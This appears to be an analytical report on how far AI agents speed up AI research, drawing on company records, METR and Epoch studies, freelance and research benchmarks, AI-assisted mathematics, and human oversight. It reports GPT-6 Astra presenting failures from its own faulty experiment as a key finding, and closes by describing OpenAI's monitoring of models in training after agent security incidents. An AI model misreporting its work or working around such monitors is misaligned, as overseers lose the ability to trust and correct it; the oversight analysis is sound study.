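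With differences that large, the overall success rate can change a lot even if the agents' skill doesn't. Suppose researchers delegated only these two kinds of task. Agents would succeed 25% of the time if all the tasks were serving code, and 47% of the time if 40% were monitoring. A change in what researchers delegate could therefore produce a rise as large as the one OpenAI reported. It probably explains only part of that rise, but OpenAI did find that agents were doing notably more monitoring by August. Changes in delegation can also hide some of the agents' improvement, because researchers trust better agents with harder work, which lowers the success rate.

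A fixed test avoids this problem. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The models' skill at this task clearly grew, but the task is ideal for them because it has a fixed goal and a score they can check every few minutes.

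Another problem is that AI judges may count faulty work as a success. Anthropic also had Claude judge Claude's coding sessions, counting a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked and needed no corrections. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session can look like a success because the engineer accepted a faulty program without noticing the fault. The AI judge may miss the fault too, especially if it has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the program.

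### Real requests are harder than test tasks

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters have relied too much on tests like METR's. Extrapolating from benchmark scores, Naam estimates that the best models in September should have been able to complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam's estimates for the work researchers delegate are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the benchmark figure is 133 and 177 times as long. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam compares the same models in both settings.

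Part of the difference may come from the requests. METR's tasks are well defined, while a researcher may ask for something vague or impossible. If 15% of requests were impossible for anyone, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's critics have raised this point. This explanation would make the agents look better, but not make them more useful to a researcher who can't tell in advance which requests are impossible.

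These figures also suggest that task length is a weak guide to what agents can do. Success falls 34 points, from 80% on 12-minute tasks to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, which are about 15 times longer. The gap between monitoring runs and writing serving code is 54 points, though some of that may also be due to length if serving tasks take longer. Still, we would expect this pattern from jagged AI, and it counts against Tadepalli's assumption that length alone decides what AI can do.

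### Which parts of research people keep

To see where people still fill the gaps, we need a list of what AI researchers do. O\*NET, the American database of occupations, is too vague for this. One of its entries for computer scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes a list of more than sixty tasks in six phases:

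| Phase | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, other groups' work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions |

Epoch AI scores each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction, and a person joins them. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the result. Epoch AI calls the scores subjective and warns that future AI might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research. For example, an AI that shares information directly with other AIs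 may never need to write a memo.

OpenAI used the six phases to sort the text its agents produce. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably monitoring and technical help, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or release a system. The amount of text probably understates how much the agents help with planning, because a one-sentence decision to drop a project might make thousands of lines of code unnecessary.

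In technical help, agents have replaced some of the gap-filling that people used to do for one another. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions went instead. An Anthropic employee regretted a similar change, calling each favour that people no longer ask of each other "a lost bid for human collaboration".

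Judgement is harder to measure. Anthropic looked for moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour that led nowhere for a while. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's actual next step. In 129 such moments, it preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been a good one, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

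A researcher who always followed Claude would therefore avoid many detours but also give up many good ideas. To benefit, the researcher would have to know when their own judgement was poor, which doctors and consultants also found difficult in the trials. The test also can't show how often researchers take detours, because Anthropic chose the moments.

Agents can do nearly all of a research project once people have chosen the problem. In April 2026, Anthropic set agents to work on whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents proposed and ran every experiment, but people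 had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, tasks that belong to Epoch AI's first two phases. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to the large models Anthropic sells.

The 26% mentioned earlier comes from Anthropic's rating of its 378 categories of research work, one of three measures in the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The other two cover how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its computing power. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, describes the 26% as the share of categories in which Claude "leads". None of the work was fully autonomous, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*. These labels resemble the top two levels of Epoch AI's scale. If they mean the same thing, a person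 still supervises and approves the results in the categories that Claude leads, so people still do part of that work, though a different part than before.

### Code has grown faster than progress

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, up from a few percent in early 2025. Engineers were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. In March, it asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI, and the median answer was four times as much.

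There are fewer measures of whether the research itself is going faster. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

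| Measure | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hours per human hour | OpenAI | Below 1 before June 2026, 3.1 in mid-August |
| Code added per engineer | Anthropic | 8 times the 2024 level by spring 2026 |
| Output per person, by staff's own estimate | Anthropic | 4 times the level without AI in March 2026 |
| Pace of model improvement | Anthropic | About 2 times the earlier pace by October 2026 |

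Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The estimate is uncertain, since other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

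METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. But outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also notes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

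Anthropic stated in a public report in August that AI did not yet speed up its research "by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report with a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

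AI progress has also accelerated before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. This acceleration began well before agents did much of the companies' research. It roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with more use of reinforcement learning. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the recent doubling at Anthropic is in addition to most of that earlier speedup. The earlier speedup also means that a jump in the index doesn't by itself show that AI is speeding up AI research.

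### Weak links, scarce chips or poor measures?

Progress could be growing more slowly than code because people are now the slowest part of the process. Under Amdahl's law, if 57% of research work became eight times faster and the rest stayed the same, research overall would go only twice as fast. There are signs of this at Anthropic, where human code review became a bottleneck as engineers produced more code, and staff now have far more ideas and prototypes than they can pursue. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Instead, employees do what the researchers call "meta-work", building tools to keep track of the agents.

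The 26% rating gives another rough check. If AI could do an unlimited amount of that 26%, the freed staff moved to the remaining work, and AI helped with nothing else, the formula for the human ceiling gives a maximum research speedup of 1.5 times with a σ of 0.3 and 2.2 times with Tadepalli's σ of 0.61. METR's estimate is between these two limits. The agreement may be a coincidence, because AI also helps with the other 74% and nobody knows whether the categories involve equal amounts of work.

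Limited computing power could also explain the difference. Researchers who write code four times faster still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares three views of how much faster staff would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. The last column below shows the pace each view implies if staff worked four times faster, assuming that a given percentage increase in their speed always raises the pace of progress by the same percentage.

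| Source of the estimate | Staff speed-up needed to double progress | Progress if staff work 4 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | About 5 times | 1.8 times |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Redwood Research understands it | About 8 times | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic, as Redwood Research interprets it | About 40 times | 1.3 times |

So even if staff did see a fourfold gain, progress could be less than twice as fast. Redwood Research is very sceptical of Anthropic's figure and also doubts that the fourfold gain is real.

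An episode at OpenAI suggests that its researchers have more work to run than its chips can handle. On August 7, the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59%, but growth in work on other models offset about 85% of that drop. OpenAI also ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since its records began in January 2025, but its supply of computing power had grown too, so agents may not explain the increase.

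Some of the difference is certainly due to poor measures. Claude lets people do jobs that nobody would have done otherwise, which add to the code but may be worth less than the projects people used to choose. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The supervising engineer thought the job would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but the company had evidently not thought them worth that much of anyone's time. Staff surveys are weak evidence too. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and noted that people estimate their own speed-up badly. The capability index is also limited, because it consists largely of tasks with clear answers, on which performance may improve faster than on other tasks.

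The records can't show how much each explanation contributes, but the answer affects how much research could speed up. If human review is the main obstacle, AI reviewers could remove much of it and research could speed up sharply without any new chips, but if chips are the main obstacle, better reviewers would make little difference. Claude already reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and the company found that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot's website. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, a doubled pace is still far below the tenfold acceleration in some takeoff models.

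### Beyond the AI companies

Records from other workplaces cover how people use AI much better than what they produce with it. For the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) examined conversations with Claude through its chatbot, which mostly consumers use, and its API, which mostly businesses use. People worked with Claude on a task, such as writing a report, slightly more often than they handed over a whole task, such as a translation, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). In 49% of jobs, people could use AI for at least a quarter of the tasks, up from 36% in early 2025.

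Even if conversations are evenly split, the work may not be, because a one-minute translation counts as much as an afternoon spent on a report. Having AI do a quarter of the tasks also raises output less than it might seem to if tasks are weak links, because the remaining tasks limit the total. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of σ = 0.3, AI doing a quarter of equal tasks without limit raises output by 13% if the freed workers are not reassigned and by 51% if they move to the remaining tasks.

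The split has probably shifted since January as agents have spread. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Users now average 20 hours a week with it, but this excludes people who found it useless and gave up. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions and examines why scientists use AI for some tasks more than others. Low use can mean that AI does a task badly, that the task happens at a laboratory bench, or that few scientists have tried using AI for it.

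Code has multiplied outside the AI companies too. In 2025, programmers saved about one billion changes on GitHub, the site where most of the world's software is built. By mid-2026, they and their agents were saving 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. Software has surely not become 14 times as useful, and in Jones and Tonetti's formula with σ at 0.3, even doubling productivity in software raises total output by only 0.7%. Spread over three years, that gain would be hard to tell apart from ordinary ups and downs in national statistics.

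Company data should show an effect sooner. Wilmers and colleagues found that as agents spread through Anthropic, the company produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts. Figures like these are needed to test a weak-link model because they cover finished work in several departments. But Anthropic builds the models and has reorganised itself around them, so its gains are probably larger than those of a typical firm.

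### What else changed at the same time

Wilmers and colleagues also followed individual employees and found that their output rose as they took up new AI tools. This rules out the possibility that the people who use AI most were simply always the most productive, but other changes at the same time could also have contributed to the rise. Suppose an engineer adds 100 lines of code a day while planning a project and 400 while building it, and starts using an agent when the building begins. Their recorded output would rise fourfold even if the agent made no difference. Sales per representative can also rise because more customers want the product. Anthropic has been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, which may be due to AI but could also happen at any company that needs more managers as it grows.

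Comparing individuals can also mislead when tasks are weak links. An engineer who produces twice as much code with an agent may fill up the review queue and slow everyone else down. Comparing people who use agents with people who don't would then make AI look successful, because the engineer's output rises while the colleagues' output falls, even though the company may gain nothing.

The companies also choose what to publish. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop held before most of these records came out, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) wrote that the available evidence was not good enough to measure the automation of AI research and depended on patchy voluntary releases. OpenAI has since published much more, but Naam complains that Anthropic still doesn't release comparably detailed data.

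A company could learn more by giving each new model to some randomly chosen teams a month before the others. Nobody would have to work without AI, which METR's programmers refused to do, and comparing whole teams would capture delays in review. The results would show only how much each model improves on the last, not AI's total contribution. To find out whether research sped up, the company would also have to compare the teams' discoveries, since counting their code would repeat the problem with the existing records.

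## Tests on whole projects and cases from mathematics

Company records mostly count pieces of work, such as lines of code or processed contracts. Tests on whole projects show whether the pieces together make something a client would accept. Suppose a project has ten essential parts, and an AI agent succeeds 99% of the time at nine of them but only 40% of the time at the tenth. A test that scored each part separately would give the agent an average of 93%. But the project fails if any part fails, so the agent would complete only 37% of projects if its failures are unrelated. If a person did the tenth part perfectly, 91% of projects would succeed.

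In most project tests, the agent works alone. The results therefore measure how much its weakest skills limit it, and give only limited evidence of what it could produce if a person filled the gaps.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and video. Most were past jobs that freelancers sold to the researchers. Each project includes the brief, the files the freelancer started from and the finished work. The freelancers took 28.9 hours per project on average, with a median of 11.5. An agent gets the brief and the files, and three people compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent passes if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

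In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Across all the agents, the evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the work, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One video ran for eight seconds instead of the eight minutes requested, and one house changed appearance between views. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents that couldn't check their own work, especially when that meant inspecting a building design or playing a game.

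Thirteen months later, the best score was 41.3%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic gave about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When tasks are weak links, a fairly modest gain in skill can produce a jump like this. If every project had 20 equally hard and unrelated parts, an agent that succeeded at 83% of the parts would complete 2.5% of projects, and one that succeeded at 96% would complete 41.3%. Completing 80% of projects would require succeeding at about 99% of the parts.

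The score counts every project equally, and agents may pass mainly on the small ones. Manus succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total price of all the projects. The index also leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see the result, so an agent that scored 100% might still need people for those.

### When it pays to try AI first

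A worker who expects AI to fail most of the time may still save time by trying it. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) worked this out in *GDPval*, an OpenAI test based on tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, and other experts compared the AI's results with a professional's without knowing which was which. If a worker lets AI try once, checks the result and redoes the whole task when it isn't good enough, then

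Expected time = AI time + checking time + failure rate × human time

Trying AI first saves time over working alone if the success rate is higher than (AI time + checking time) / human time. In GDPval, a task took a professional 404 minutes on average, and checking the AI's work took 109 minutes. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes, so it had to succeed at least 28% of the time to save time. It matched or beat the professional on about 39% of tasks. The table shows the result for GPT-5 and for other success rates, using the same times.

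| AI's success rate | Expected time in minutes | Speed compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 437 | 0.9 times |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 | 1.1 times |
| 60% | 275 | 1.5 times |
| 80% | 194 | 2.1 times |
| 100% | 114 | 3.6 times |

GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as a professional, but using it would have made the professional only 12% faster. Even an AI that never failed would make them only 3.6 times as fast if they still checked everything, because nearly all their remaining time would go to checking. If they could then check ten times as fast, they would work 26 times as fast overall. At GPT-5's success rate, the same improvement in checking would make them only 1.5 times as fast, up from 1.1. As in the earlier oversight example, faster checks matter more as AI improves.

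The formula assumes the worst case, in which the worker throws away each failed AI attempt and starts over. If repairing a bad attempt took half as long as starting over, GPT-5 would make the professional 1.7 times as fast. But the formula also assumes that the check catches every failure, which the experiments described earlier give little reason to expect.

Instead of redoing the task, the worker could ask the AI to try again. If every attempt had the same 39% chance of success, the expected time would fall to 291 minutes. Retrying is less useful when the AI's skills are uneven. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, and always failed on another third. Retrying a task from the second group only gives the worker another failed attempt to check.

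The Remote Labor Index gives a more favourable result, because its evaluators needed only 11.4 minutes on average to judge a project. At a 41.3% success rate, trying AI first would cut the expected human time per project from 28.9 hours to about 17. However, the evaluators could look at a freelancer's finished version, which a real client wouldn't have. The saving would also be smaller if the agent passed mainly on short projects.

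### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI tests models on work that its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research. A model's score is the share of Epoch AI's requirements that it meets, and a score of 100% means that Epoch AI could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in October 2026. The paper still counts this as failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it.

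A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

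A single bad judgement can spoil otherwise competent work. In an example from October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The analysis looked complete, but anyone who relied on it would have drawn the wrong conclusion. To fix the report, a person would have had to notice the faulty setup and rerun the experiment.

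Hong and colleagues point out that the models may be meeting the easier requirements first, so a model that scores 82% may leave people with more than 18% of the work. If the other 18% of requirements took half of an employee's time, handing over everything else would at most double the employee's output, and looking for the model's mistakes would reduce that gain.

No model met the standard on any task, partly because of how Epoch AI runs the test. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. A test that removes the tasks AI has mastered will always make AI look far from ready. A fixed list of tasks, including those already handed over to AI, would better measure how much of the job is left.

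### A 27-hour time horizon

AI has improved very quickly on METR's tidy, automatically scored tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If the trend continued, the time horizon would exceed a full working month in less than ten months.

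The trend is more certain than the 27-hour figure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting the attempts on which people failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time as well.

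Equal proportional increases in the time a task takes people aren't equally hard for AI either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found almost no difference in difficulty between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take 30. Beyond 30 minutes, longer tasks were steadily harder. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Early growth in time horizons may have overstated how fast AI was improving, but this doesn't account for the recent growth, which came on much longer tasks.

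Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Performance on these harder-to-score tasks is improving too, though from a lower level.

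Half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index took freelancers less than 11.5 hours, so a model with a 27-hour time horizon should complete well over half of them if length alone made a task hard. The best published score is 41.3%. The comparison is rough, since METR's tasks are mostly about software and the freelance projects often involve sound, images or 3D models. METR expects time horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude, and has found that agents do substantially worse when someone judges the whole result than when it is scored by automatic tests. OpenAI's records of its own agents, described earlier, show a similar gap between tests and real requests.

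### Open-ended AI research

Because research has no answer key, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that human researchers had already answered in unpublished work. One question came from a paper on the personas that language models adopt, and the other from a paper on detecting when a model that works with tables is given data unlike its training data. Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

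The graders rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas were also good, and both graders recognised approaches they had tried early in their own work.

The agents then gave up on the good ideas too soon. They tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets, got disappointing results and moved on to something less ambitious. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other failed to build a detector with the few signals it tried and concluded that no such signal existed, which the grader called "a huge leap". Both spent less than half of their $3,000.

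The agents had access to AI reviewers, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. It raised many of the faults that the human graders later found, but it listed the fatal ones among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it, but because both papers were bad, they can't tell whether the reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

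A human supervisor might have filled this gap without much effort by looking at the work on the second day and sending the agent back to its best idea with a larger dataset. The study didn't test this kind of supervision, so it shows that the agents failed as independent researchers but not how useful they would be as assistants.

Other reasons for caution are that the sample is only two papers and that the graders knew an AI had written them. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, but newer models have come out since. They couldn't use Anthropic's strongest model at the time because the company had limited its ability to do AI research. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators expected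 the agents to get stuck on technical errors, so even specialists misjudged where the agents would fail.

In their Normal Tech essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) use Amdahl's law to explain what this could mean for a takeoff. If many bottlenecks remain and are hard to remove, even making the parts of research that suit AI a hundred times faster would speed up the whole only a little. If the bottlenecks are easy to remove, they expect dramatic gains.

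How much AI speeds up research depends on how much of the work suits it. A hundredfold speed-up of half the work doubles the pace of research. If 80% of the work suits AI, the pace rises 4.8-fold, and at 95% it rises 17-fold, which is a very fast takeoff by the standards of most models. The argument also assumes that open-ended work is essential. Kapoor and Narayanan leave open whether it is, though they doubt that progress on narrow, measurable tasks would be enough for explosive growth.

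They do expect rapid progress in making AI systems cheaper and faster, because a program can measure the improvement. In Tadepalli's model, slow progress in efficiency is the most likely reason for a takeoff to fail. Agents may therefore speed up the research that is scarcest in the model, even if they are weakest at research that needs imagination.

### Four results in mathematics

AI has produced exceptional results in mathematics in the past few months. People's contributions ranged from the whole original argument to almost nothing. All four cases below involve Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs.

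The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026, that he had found with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", he said in a remark quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026). Alpöge filled a demanding gap by supplying direction, and Claude carried the argument further than he could.

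The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. At ten seconds a line, a person would need more than twenty working years to read it, so no ordinary panel of referees could have approved it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent computer checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A version of 76,000 lines, which a person could read in about five weeks at the same pace, followed within the week. Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed both versions in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

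People had already supplied the ideas for proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, with help from Richard Taylor. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked version of the proof. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under a single researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). The agents had to spell out even the steps that a human reader would accept as obvious. Checking their work would have overwhelmed the researcher, but the proof checker Lean did it, so the researcher could rely on a finished piece of the proof without reading it.

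Formalizing the classification of finite simple groups was a larger job of the same kind. The classification lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries, and its original proof, by many mathematicians, takes up about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math (2026) reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that its staff directed dozens of agents, which produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. Lean saved human referees time and exposed errors they had missed in the published arguments, most of them minor.

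In the fourth case, AI found the central idea by itself. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of simple logical conditions can all be true at once. Most computer scientists believed that solving it must take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core of the company's algorithm on October 16 with no human input.

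Running such an algorithm on examples can't show that it is always fast enough. That requires a proof. OpenAI's algorithm came with a proof in Lean, so other researchers didn't have to spend months looking for a hidden mistake. They worked on understanding the proof instead, and posted simpler ones within days (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026).

### What cheap checking changes

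These results depended on very capable models, but automatic checking let people make full use of that skill. If an AI has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, it needs 100 attempts on average. A person who checked each one for 109 minutes, as in GDPval, would spend 182 hours. With Lean, checking takes only computing power and none of the person's time. Many attempts can then make up for a low success rate, provided that they differ enough from one another.

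A computer can also check each step before the AI builds on it. If an AI gets each step of a ten-step argument right half the time, and the computer checks only the finished argument, the AI needs 1,024 attempts on average, or more than 10,000 steps. Checking each step and repeating the ones that fail reduces this to about 20 steps. This removes much of the risk in long chains of AI work and lets dozens of agents use one another's results without passing on mistakes.

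Quick, easy checks also help train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that succeed, which is much easier if a program can check whether each solution works. Newsroom America attributes the large gains in coding and mathematics to this, and notes that the method is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success may take years to confirm.

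Few other fields have all these advantages. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state, however long a proof might be, so people could confirm that a computer had checked the right claim. A business program may need a specification almost as long as the program, and it can pass every test and still do something the customer didn't want. Chemists can use AI to propose thousands of molecules, but they have to make and test the promising ones. An architect's client may know a good design on sight but still has to look at each one.

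The closest parallels are problems with a reliable automatic score, such as making code run faster or fitting more components on a chip. Some parts of AI research are like this, and AI could speed them up enormously. Other parts resemble the two rejected papers, where the agents could run any experiment they liked but could not reliably tell which idea was worth another day of work.

Mathematics has such parts too. Lean checks whether a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem is important, and it doesn't explain why a result is true or what to try next. If AI makes proofs abundant, mathematicians may spend more of their time choosing questions and making sense of the answers. They would keep this scarce work as long as they did it better than AI, but the 3-SAT algorithm shows that AI can now find key ideas too.

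## Evidence on whether human oversight lasts

People could lose the job of overseeing AI in several ways. Companies might hand the decisions to AI. People might keep the decisions but lack the time or skill to make them well. AI might become so good at checking that a person's approval adds nothing. When a company says humans are still in charge, it usually means only that they still make the decisions.

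### The power to stop

In July 2026, OpenAI staff stopped some of the company's most important training after security incidents involving its agents. They shut down the service that ran code for models in training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August while staff tested safeguards on smaller runs, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

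The pause shows that people there can still stop a training run, even at great cost to the company. But they acted after the incidents, so the pause is weak evidence that routine checks would catch a problem in time.

Stopping one model may also do little to slow the company's research. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, work on other models offset about 85% of the 59% drop in Astra's computing power. OpenAI reports that the other models' allocation rose by 17.2%. These figures imply that the other models were already using about three times as much computing power as Astra, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The data cover one week and one kind of training, but OpenAI expects the same in general because researchers will find other uses for chips that a rule frees up. To slow the research, people would need to control the company's total computing power.

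The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling full automation unfulfilling and dangerous. They want people to keep a role, and expect it to include "deciding what is worth doing" in the long term. That is narrower than oversight, since someone can choose a goal without being able to tell whether the AI pursued it.

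### Thirty minutes to decide

After the July incidents, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models in training. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to larger AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning it wrote down. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

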